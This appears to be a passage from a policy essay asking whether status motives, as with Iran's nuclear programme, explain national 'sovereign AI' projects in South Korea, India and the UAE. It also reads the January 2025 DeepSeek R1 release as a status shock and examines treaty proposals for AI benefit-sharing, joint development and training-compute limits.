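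The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. This fits Prosser's prediction about isolation, but other explanations fit equally well. Iran may have wanted protection from a more hostile United States, or something to trade for an end to the sanctions.

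Events in 2023 and 2024 are a slightly better test, because Iran's diplomatic position improved while its main security problems remained. It restored relations with Saudi Arabia in a deal brokered by China, then joined two groups in which China and Russia are leading members, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Iran still went on enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which counts against the idea that recognition alone would be enough. It doesn't refute Prosser, who thought Iran also needed to feel safer, and who put most weight on recognition from the United States.

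Since then Iran has become much less safe. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, and a new war began on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to return under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, according to *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026). *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reported that they had still not got into the key sites by late October. In September the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but the referral was largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto new sanctions. A symbolic rebuke is unlikely to change the behaviour of a government that cares about its safety, and Prosser would expect it to aggravate one that feels slighted.

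Iranian calls to leave the NPT have been mostly about safety. Diao and Shadati report that the Assembly of Experts, in its November appeal, cited threats and said Iran could no longer place its hopes in the responsible international bodies. Press TV, Iranian state television's English-language service, makes a similar case in *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), which attributes a loss of confidence in international safeguards to the attacks on nuclear sites. Although an attacked country has every reason to present itself in public as acting in self-defence, the attacks on Iran were real.

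Prosser's other route for Iran looks no more promising. It required the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, to lose political influence. One sign of that would have been fewer Guard members in high office, but by November 2026 the head of the National Security Council was Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guard for 16 years.

Rezaei said that month that Iran had not decided whether to change its nuclear doctrine, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The doctrine still officially excludes nuclear weapons. This may mean that some Iranian leaders still see a benefit in restraint, as Prosser hoped. But a government whose nuclear sites have been bombed in two wars would also have good reason to hide a decision to build the bomb.

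## Does a national AI programme work as a status symbol?

Training a national AI model is much less dangerous for a government than building a bomb. No treaty forbids it, and South Korea and India do not risk sanctions or an attack for it. Even a weak wish for status could therefore affect the decision, as it could with buying fighter jets. But the low risk also makes the motive harder to detect, because a government that wants jobs, security or better public services can also fund a model at little risk.

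### What governments mean by sovereign AI

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that people define sovereign AI so differently that they struggle to discuss its effects. Sellers have added to the confusion. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, describe how companies now market "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models to governments. The term covers at least four things:

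| What the state has | Example | What it could show others | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained from scratch | Falcon (United Arab Emirates) | Scientific and engineering skill | A foreign developer withdrawing its model |
| A foreign open model adapted for local use | TAIDE (Taiwan) | Some skill, though the original developer did the hardest part | The same, until the model is out of date |
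| Data centres on its territory | Stargate UAE | Money and electricity | Losing access to computers abroad |
| Control of data | Laws on who may hold government records | Very little | Foreign courts or companies obtaining the data |

In each case, control is a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers.

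Training a model from scratch is the closest of the four to a nuclear test, because it shows that a country's engineers can do something difficult. Adapting a foreign model is a cheaper way to become less dependent. According to Lawfare, Taiwan spent $7.4 million adapting Llama 2 and Llama 3, open models from the American company Meta, by training them further on local texts. Taiwan can run the result on its own computers, and Meta cannot switch it off. This would give a government worried about dependence much of what it wants, but it is unlikely to impress foreigners.

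None of the four ends a state's dependence on foreign chips. A commentary in Fortune (2025) calls this the "sovereign AI paradox" and gives the example of Stargate UAE, a $20 billion project with the American company OpenAI that relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

If a national model confers status the way the bomb is supposed to, the first four of these statements should be true. The fifth, if true, would be evidence that governments want a national model for the status.

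1. Other governments can see the achievement.
2. A clear line separates the states that have it from those that don't.
3. Few states have it.
4. Leading states treat it as a mark of rank.
5. States pay more for it than its use justifies.

A released model is visible because anyone can put questions to it and independent testers publish its scores. This visibility helps a country's status only if the model is good. A country can pass off a disappointing nuclear test as a success, but everyone can see when its language model scores half as well as rival models.

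A bigger problem is that the only kind of model most governments can afford isn't scarce. Many countries have a national model, while few have a frontier one. Lawfare lists a Nordic-language model to which the Swedish government contributed about $560,000. Mongolia has a national model too, made by the start-up Egune AI. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), it had about 20,000 daily users when ChatGPT had around 700 million a week, and is likely to struggle to become more than a symbolic project that boosts national pride.

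Officials in leading states do talk about AI as a ranking. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, called the United States "the global leader" in the field. South Korea's statutory AI plan for 2026–28 aims to make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers, Digital Today reports. But both claims concern a country's overall position, and neither treats owning a national model as membership of a club. The nearest equivalent to the NPT's two classes of state was an American rule of January 2025, the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have sorted countries into tiers for access to chips based on how far Washington trusted them, not on what they had built.

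It is also hard to show that governments overpay. South Korea plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a frontier model. Suppose that losing foreign AI would cost the country 100 trillion won, and that a national model would prevent half of the loss. The investment would be worth making if the chance of a cut-off were above

4.7 ÷ 50 = 9.4 per cent

If the national model were so far behind that it prevented only a tenth of the loss, the chance would have to be above 47 per cent. The losses are invented, and the government might recover some of its money through the shares it will receive. But the example shows that people who disagree about the risk will disagree about whether the price is too high, and that a model far behind the frontier is poor insurance as well as a poor status symbol.

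### Can rankings and "firsts" supply a clear line?

Because AI models improve by degrees, any threshold a government sets soon goes out of date. South Korea launched its national model project in June 2025 with a target of 95 per cent of the performance of leading global models. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the government had acknowledged that the goal was harder to reach, particularly since the appearance of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. By then, the ministry in charge had adopted a "moving target", adjusting its goals and criteria every six months (Edaily).

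Rankings let a government present gradual improvement as a position in the world. In its plan for 2026, the South Korean science ministry promised a model among the world's top ten and made becoming a top-three AI power its highest priority (Asia Business Daily, *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*). It later listed as an achievement the country's third place in evaluations by Stanford University and the testing company Artificial Analysis (Digital Today). The United States and China are far ahead, so third may be the best place any other country can hope for. The position also depends on whether one ranks countries or models. In August 2026 the best South Korean model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index.

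A rule that engineers must train the model from scratch comes closer to the line between nuclear and non-nuclear explosions. In January 2026 South Korea's government eliminated Naver Cloud, a leading contender, although its model had passed the performance tests. Naver had used a vision encoder, the part of a model that processes images, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it failed the originality test (Digital Today). But a model has many parts, and engineers can disagree about how many must be new. After Naver's exit, officials considered differentiated standards and points for originality, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Awarding points would make originality a matter of degree again.

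National claims to be first in AI rely on categories narrow enough for the country to come first. AAP's *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model* announces one such first, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes a Sarvam AI model as India's first sovereign large language model. Every country can have a first national model, so the claim is more likely to please people at home than to impress other governments.

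Hosting an AI summit is a clear distinction because few countries get to do it. But it shows diplomatic standing more than technical ability, and the role soon passes to another country. A summit can also embarrass its host in front of the audience it was meant to impress. India unveiled three national models at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but Kanchwala (2026) recalls in *AI Summit 2026* that the event also made headlines because someone had passed off Chinese robot dogs as Indian.

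### South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates

| | South Korea | India | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for all AI projects in 2026; 4.7 trillion won planned for a frontier model | About 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission | Undisclosed for Falcon; $20 billion for Stargate UAE |
| Models | Three teams still competing: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage | Twelve planned, including Sarvam-105B and Param2 17B | Falcon, with open weights |
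| Aims | A top-ten model and a place among the top three AI powers | Self-reliance and Indian languages | Strategic autonomy |
| Distance from the frontier | Best remaining team scored 37 on an index where the tenth-placed model scored 47 | Official advice against frontier-scale models | A recent Falcon model used about 256 Nvidia H100 chips |

South Korea's AI budget for 2026 was nearly triple the previous year's, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The number of Indian models comes from India's Press Information Bureau. France also backs a national developer, Mistral, but Mistral is a private company, so it is harder to compare with these state programmes.

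South Korea publishes enough to measure its progress. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports the Artificial Analysis scores of the four teams in the second round: 47 for Motif Technologies, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Upstage scored 79 per cent of Motif's total. Motif ranked tenth in the world, so Upstage was even further behind the leading model and well short of the 95 per cent target, at least on this index.

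The government eliminated Motif anyway. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, explains that benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, including 25 from the Artificial Analysis index. Experts awarded 35 points and users 25. Motif lost because it did worse on usability. A government that cared only about its place in the rankings would have kept the team with the highest score, so Motif's elimination is good evidence that practical use mattered too.

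The decision about Naver is more ambiguous. A Chinese component makes little difference to a civil servant who wants a document translated, but it matters to a government that fears hidden flaws or wants engineers who can build every part themselves, and also to one that wants to call the model its own. In December 2025 President Lee Jae-myung asked officials whether the goal was AI that everyone could benefit from or sovereign AI itself. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon answered that they would build the sovereign model and then base public services on it.

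By October 2026 Bae was saying the government aimed to bring the national models closer to the level of the open-weight models people use around the world. If the project succeeds, South Korea will have paid for models similar to those it can download for free, but it will also have people who know how to build the next one.

India's government has argued against competing on size. The chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* in its annual Economic Survey calls "pursuing scale for its own sake" neither efficient nor necessary. IANS's *India's own AI path focused on development, not dominance* (2026) describes the approach as treating AI as a practical economic tool rather than a race for technological prestige. But India could hardly have outspent the Americans, so the government may be rejecting scale because it can't afford it. Three weeks later the education minister, Dharmendra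 Pradhan, called the models launched at the summit a defining moment in India's path to self-reliance (News On AIR's *Union Minister Pradhan lauds roll-out of AI models by Sarvam and BharatGen* (2026)).

### Fear of being cut off

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and other governments could see that they might be next. In January 2025 it announced the worldwide tier system. In May it said it would not enforce the system, and South Korea launched its national project the following month. The timing is consistent with a fear of being cut off, but also with a reaction to the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek that January.

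In the autumn of 2026, South Korea made its second decision, to add a frontier project. Officials traced it to the April preview of Claude Mythos, which they thought had moved global competition into a new phase (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Bae warned that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Such a gap could threaten a country's rank, economy and safety at once.

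A new American rule gives governments more reason to worry, though it took effect on 19 November 2026, too late to have caused any of these decisions. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted American chips by renting them in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

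The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, so a Malaysian company may need a US licence for chips that an American-owned competitor nearby can import without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. But in under two years the United States had announced a worldwide licensing system, declined to enforce it, repealed most of it and imposed new controls. A government could want some protection from such changes even if it did not care about prestige.

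A national model provides only limited protection, because it needs the same chips. South Korea's frontier project would spend 3.9 trillion of its 4.7 trillion won (83 per cent) on 10,000 Nvidia processors, a technology that Washington controls. Chips already delivered would keep working after a cut-off, but they would soon be out of date.

### How governments respond to foreign offers

South Korea has accepted foreign help without giving up its own models. OpenAI (2025) describes partnerships with Samsung, SK and the science ministry, and praises the country for balancing a sovereign AI ecosystem with foreign partnerships. De Gaulle, by contrast, turned down American missiles. South Korea's decision to keep its own models suggests that it wants something OpenAI can't supply, but that could be independence as easily as status, since a foreign company can withdraw its service.

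The United Arab Emirates has received a more generous offer. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), an American rule of July 2026, lets the country's government agencies and two Emirati AI companies import advanced chips without a licence. But the two companies will have to apply for approval again if they have not become American by 6 April 2027. A government that wanted national champions to show off would dislike this condition more than one that wanted computing power. If the companies become American, that will count against a prestige motive, although the Emirates could still take pride in having enormous data centres on its territory.

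### Languages, industry and defence

Governments also want models that work in their own languages and respect local values. India's three summit models support 22 Indian languages and are meant for public administration, voice services and offline use. In Southeast Asia, Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models* reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned the American model Grok after it let users make sexualised images of women and children. A country with its own model gives up less by banning a foreign one. Language is a weaker explanation for Falcon, whose developers trained it mainly on English. Taiwan's example also shows that a government can get a model suited to its language without training one from scratch.

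Economic interest explains national AI programmes at least as plausibly as status does. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) attribute the competition to hopes of economic gain, competitive advantage and national power, though power may also raise a country's standing. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) treats the decision as a practical one, in which governments usually combine bought and home-built systems. Barnhart's 2022 paper connects emerging technologies with prestige, but its Soviet examples come from the space race. Commentators more readily see symbolism in AI policy. TechRadar, for instance, praises a South Korean scheme of AI vouchers for businesses because it spreads the technology instead of pursuing symbols.

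Companies have their own reasons to encourage national programmes. The blog ICTworks argues that the loudest advocate of sovereign AI is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such projects use. Huang told a 2024 summit in Dubai that every country needs sovereign AI. In South Korea, the vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said that the companies in the national competition had told the government that reaching the frontier would take something like the new project. The companies may be right, but they also stand to benefit, which fits the domestic politics model. Bae used to run LG AI Research, one of the three teams still competing (The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed*).

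Public competition also affects the companies' prestige. Ryu admitted that South Korea's contest had created a stigma for the teams it eliminated. Motif had the best benchmark score but still risked looking like a failure, because every customer knew that other customers had seen it lose.

Finally, governments may want domestic AI for defence. Chatham House considers national security a pressing reason for most countries to invest in it. South Korea's ministry gives national security as one purpose of the frontier project, and Bae has cited cyberattacks. A government that wanted a model mainly for defence would probably restrict access to it. South Korea plans to publish its existing national models as open source, which suits industry and display better than defence. It has not yet settled how to organise the frontier project, and keeping that model closed would make the security explanation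 more convincing.

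## DeepSeek in January 2025: a model release read as a change in national rank

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an AI model called R1 that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Within a week American commentators were comparing it with Sputnik, and within a month the governments of India and South Korea had announced plans for their own models.

These reactions can be read as the result of a status shock, a public event that changes what states believe other states believe about a ranking. This applies O'Neill's account of prestige to a sudden change. Suppose every government thinks that China is a year behind the United States in AI, and thinks that the others agree. If one country's spies discover that the gap is only a month, China's standing stays the same because nobody else knows. If a Chinese company releases a model that anyone can try, every government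 can see how small the gap is and knows that the others can see it too. Even if every government had already discovered this in private, the release would still cause a status shock, because it would change what each expected the others to think.

R1's release could also be read as news about profits or military power, which matter to shareholders and generals whether or not they care about national rank.

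### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek had published an earlier model, V3, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of its final training run as

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

Most of those hours went on the main stage of training, which used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 54 days. The company said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, because it covers only an assumed rent for the chips.

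DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put the cost of this stage at another $294,000. Many people compared the $5.576 million with the billions American companies were spending on AI, but those billions also paid for data centres, staff and failed experiments.

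DeepSeek's own tests gave these scores:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The o1 scores came from official reports, because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. The scores were for a version dated 17 December 2024, so R1 had caught up in mathematics and programming with a model about a month old, though it scored lower on factual knowledge. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". It also published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone use them commercially.

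### A week's delay

On 24 January R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025). Nvidia's shares fell by 16.86 per cent that day, the largest one-day loss of market value by any company, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The Edge Singapore puts the previous record, also Nvidia's, at about $279 billion.

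The timing is some of the best evidence for a status shock. By 27 January, V3's low cost had been public for a month, DeepSeek had already claimed that V3 was comparable to leading American models, and R1 had been available since 20 January. R1 did not change during that week, but far more people tried it and saw that others were impressed. Similarly, the Soviet Union's missile announcement a few weeks before Sputnik drew much less attention than the satellite did.

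Investors may also have taken a week to react simply because they needed that time to read the R1 paper and work out what it meant for the companies they owned. R1 did provide technical news beyond V3, because it showed that DeepSeek could match a model designed for difficult reasoning.

### What investors were reacting to

The fall in Nvidia's share price is weak evidence about national rank. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so investors who thought good models would need fewer chips had reason to sell its shares, whatever country the developers were in. Investors mainly worried about whether spending on AI infrastructure would keep growing.

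Share prices in South Korea support this explanation. Asia News Network's *DeepSeek’s advice for South Korea’s AI ambitions* reports that shares in the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix fell sharply, while shares in the internet companies Naver and Kakao rose. Investors reacting to a change in South Korea's rank would have had no obvious reason to treat these companies differently. Cheaper AI easily explains the difference, because it could hurt companies that sell chips and help companies that use them.

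### Sputnik and the American reaction

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Rampell (2025) wrote on the website of Andreessen's firm that Sputnik did little more than beep, but it frightened the United States into an expensive crash programme that put people on the moon (*Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*). Investors in American technology have an interest in this comparison, because a similar programme might benefit their companies.

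The public could check R1 for themselves by downloading an app, just as they could check Sputnik by tuning a radio. But Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas R1 crossed no clear technical line and only matched a model that an American company already had. R1 was surprising mainly because, as Zakaria observed in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Americans had assumed their lead was massive.

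Zakaria thought the episode was in some ways more important than Sputnik. Few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one, and DeepSeek was a private company. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, replied that the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. That objection to the comparison still fits a status shock quite well, because a country worried about its rank will react strongly to a small change in it.

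CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* also rejects the Sputnik label. It notes that just before the Lunar New Year, three other Chinese developers announced models they said could match o1, and suggests that the Chinese government probably coordinated the releases. If so, Beijing may have wanted to impress foreigners. The developers also had an ordinary reason to hurry, since the week-long holiday was about to begin.

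President Trump told House Republicans on 27 January that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also welcomed getting the same results for less money, and reassured his audience, "We're always first" (Townhall). The remarks show that he thought Republicans would care about being first, but a president worried only about American companies' sales could have said much the same, so they don't show that he feared losing the respect of other governments.

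The United States did not immediately launch a crash programme. Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure a few days before the sell-off (Meyer 2025). On 30 January the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China proposed a security measure, asking the national security adviser to consider restricting the chips that DeepSeek relied on (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025)). They were also worried about Americans' data. Restricting chips might slow Chinese developers, but it would do little to restore the impression of American superiority that R1 had damaged.

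Press coverage gives some support to the status reading. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek’s AI*, a university commentary on the coverage, finds that reports treated R1's openness as an implicit threat to the American lead. But journalists like stories about races, and may have described one regardless of what governments thought. A survey would be better evidence if it asked officials, before and after the release, which country they thought other governments considered the leader.

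### Pride and caution in China

Many Chinese people were openly proud. A magazine employee in Beijing told Reuters that she was proud of DeepSeek's popularity overseas, and a student was pleased that a Chinese company could match Meta and OpenAI. Their pride depended partly on what foreigners thought, which makes it closer to prestige than the private pride of Israel's leaders. A military commentator quoted in the same report drew a more practical conclusion, that American sanctions had completely failed.

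Officials were more careful. An essay by the Communist Party's publicity department in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, warned against both boasting and despair about Chinese technology (translated in Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek*, 2025). The essay mistakenly gave the cost of R1 as $5.576 million, which was the figure for V3. *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025), in the state-owned China Daily, played down the Sputnik comparison but called China's rise "unstoppable".

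This modesty could be countersignalling, since foreigners were already praising DeepSeek and Chinese officials had little need to join in. But officials also had a practical reason for it, because boasting about having overtaken the United States would have made tighter American controls more likely. The Global Times, another state-run newspaper, used DeepSeek's success to argue that the existing controls had failed and that the two countries should cooperate (Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?*).

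DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met China's two most senior leaders within a month. On 20 January he attended a symposium held by the premier, Li Qiang, as the only guest from a language-model company. According to Geopolitechs, he went straight after having the company release R1. R1 was not yet famous abroad, so the invitation suggests that the government already considered the company important.

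On 17 February Liang was among the dozens of entrepreneurs who met President Xi Jinping. DeepSeek was already famous, but Liang was not one of the six business speakers listed in *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?* (Guo Meiping, 2025). The speakers included the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD and an animal-feed company. The meeting was meant to encourage private business in general, so Liang's attendance is only modest evidence that Xi saw DeepSeek as a national champion.

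### Did other governments change their plans?

On 30 January India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that at least six developers could build Indian foundation models within ten months. The government invited proposals the same day. The plan was much older than DeepSeek's January release, although the timing makes it look like a reaction. The cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and the announcement published by PMIndia included money for Indian foundation models. Aryan (2025), in *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*, reports that officials had been working on the framework for 18 months and had received bids in December to supply the chips.

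DeepSeek may still have affected the date and the ambitious deadline. Vaishnaw argued that India could succeed because DeepSeek had needed about 2,000 chips and India would have nearly 15,000 high-end ones. This argument is about cost, and a government that had always wanted a model but thought it too expensive would have reacted to V3's price in the same way, whatever it felt about its rank.

South Korea is a better example of a government changing its plans. It had set up a presidential AI committee in September 2024, so its AI ambitions also predated R1. But on 20 February 2025 the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, announced a new "World Best LLM" project and a national team to carry it out (Asia Business Daily's *Selecting a 'National Representative AI Team' to Develop World-Class AI Models*). A year later Asia Business Daily described the national model project as a response to DeepSeek.

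Lim (2025), in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*, reports that Choi suggested countries, not just companies, were now competing in AI. According to Bernama, he also called DeepSeek both a risk and an opportunity for South Korea as a latecomer. The opportunity was presumably to catch up cheaply. South Korea still planned to acquire 10,000 chips within the year, about five times as many as it had at the end of 2023. It may have wanted rank as well as a usable model, but cheaper training also makes each chip more productive, and fear of being cut off from American chips could have led to the same decision.

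Both governments could have used R1 instead of building a model. Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek on Indian servers, which would address worries about sending data to China. India still wanted its own models, for reasons that could include language, distrust of a Chinese developer and pride.

### What lasted

A year after the release, Siegler's *DeepSought* (2026) called it "more of a hiccup" than a Sputnik moment, because cheap open models had not displaced the expensive American ones. American companies still led in November 2026.

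Chinese developers did better among open-weight models, but DeepSeek had strong rivals at home, such as Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi). Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that in January 2026 the head of MiniMax, another developer, became the second guest from an AI company at the premier's symposium, after Liang. This rivalry matters more to DeepSeek than to China, because China's rank does not depend on which of its companies is ahead.

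Some American companies have also adopted Chinese models, including Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen. A company that chooses a model for its price would choose it even if nobody else admired it, so the choice doesn't show respect for China. But if the models became hard to replace, China could gain some influence over American companies without gaining any prestige.

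## Could AI treaties and shared benefits satisfy a demand for standing?

Some researchers and diplomats hope that countries will limit their AI development in return for a share of its benefits. Whether they will depends partly on what they want, because a government that wants better hospitals may be happy to use somebody else's model, while one that wants to be among the makers of AI may not. India and South Korea decided to build their own models even though DeepSeek had given every government a strong one for free.

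### Access in return for restraint

The simplest bargain resembles Atoms for Peace. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes how it could work. A state with leading developers offers other countries cheap access to those developers' models or to computing power. In return, those countries adopt common safety rules and perhaps drop their own risky projects. They keep access as long as they comply.

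Subsidised access could be worth a lot. In January 2025 ChatGPT's standard paid version cost $20 a month worldwide, or $240 a year. Even in the richest country that the World Bank classes as low-income, that was about 21 per cent of average annual income. But a subsidy would do little for a government's standing, because people in most countries can already buy the same service.

Access could also give the recipient more to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines two options for a project led by the United States and its allies. Users in every participating country could connect to one central service, or the project could give a copy of the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which would adapt it and offer it to local users. Under the second option, a government could hold a ceremony to open the local service, and local engineers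 could take credit for adapting the model, though everyone would know that the project had trained it.

Dennis and colleagues warn that such a bargain could leave the recipient more dependent. The supplier might break its promise after the recipient has given up its own programme, or forbid the recipient to develop a competing model. Sharing technology could also encourage the racing it is meant to prevent, because a country that gets close to the leader may decide it has a chance of winning.

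### A share of the money

Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. They would commit before earning such profits, when the promise cost them little. If a company later crossed the threshold, a trust or an international body would distribute the money. Alternatively, a group of governments could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally.

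Recipients have reason to doubt such promises. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon the cap to attract investment. Governments are not much more reliable, since only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

Money would give a government income but no part in making AI, and payments directly to individuals would bypass the government. But a government that wanted a national model for prestige could spend its share on one, so a payment meant to encourage restraint would need a separate limit on training.

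### A joint project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, but the draft is specific enough to show what each country would get.

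The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight would hold 15 per cent between them, or about 1.9 per cent each if split equally. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, however few shares they held.

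The founders would also host the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would have access to a switch that could shut the data centres down and would hold part of the encrypted model.

Other countries could buy some of the remaining shares, which would bring them profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. A country that stayed out would count as "in good standing" if it did not attack members or train very large models without permission. It would get restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of a 10 per cent stake reserved for all countries in good standing. Half of that stake would go to countries equally and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive

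5 ÷ 193 + 5 × 0.18 ≈ 0.93 per cent

Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board, so India would need to buy shares to get a seat. New Zealand, with about five million people, would be a founder and get a free stake roughly twice the size of India's.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that this design is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite network. The American share of Intelsat started at about 61 per cent and later fell, so unequal shares need not be permanent. The AGI treaty would likewise be interim, and its members would replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

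A joint laboratory could also offer scientists from smaller countries a share of the credit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for one, under names such as the "Multinational AGI Consortium". Forethought's project would offer them less credit, because it would hire existing companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to develop the AI.

### Inspections and a limit on training

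Some proposals would create an inspection agency like the IAEA. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes one version in which a country could earn a certificate only if it restricted its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Certified countries would keep access to one another's markets and gain some assurance that the others were following the same rules.

An agency can also offer important positions to countries without the technology it inspects. The IAEA's board has 35 members, and the agency's last three directors-general came from Egypt, Japan and Argentina, none of which has nuclear weapons.

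Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model:

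- Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing.
- Below 10²², developers would need no permission.

The middle band would include many national models. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the values that training sets) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text. For a fairly small model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that is

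6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³

South Korea or India could train such a model only if both the United States and China agreed, and a model with ten times as many parameters would be illegal.

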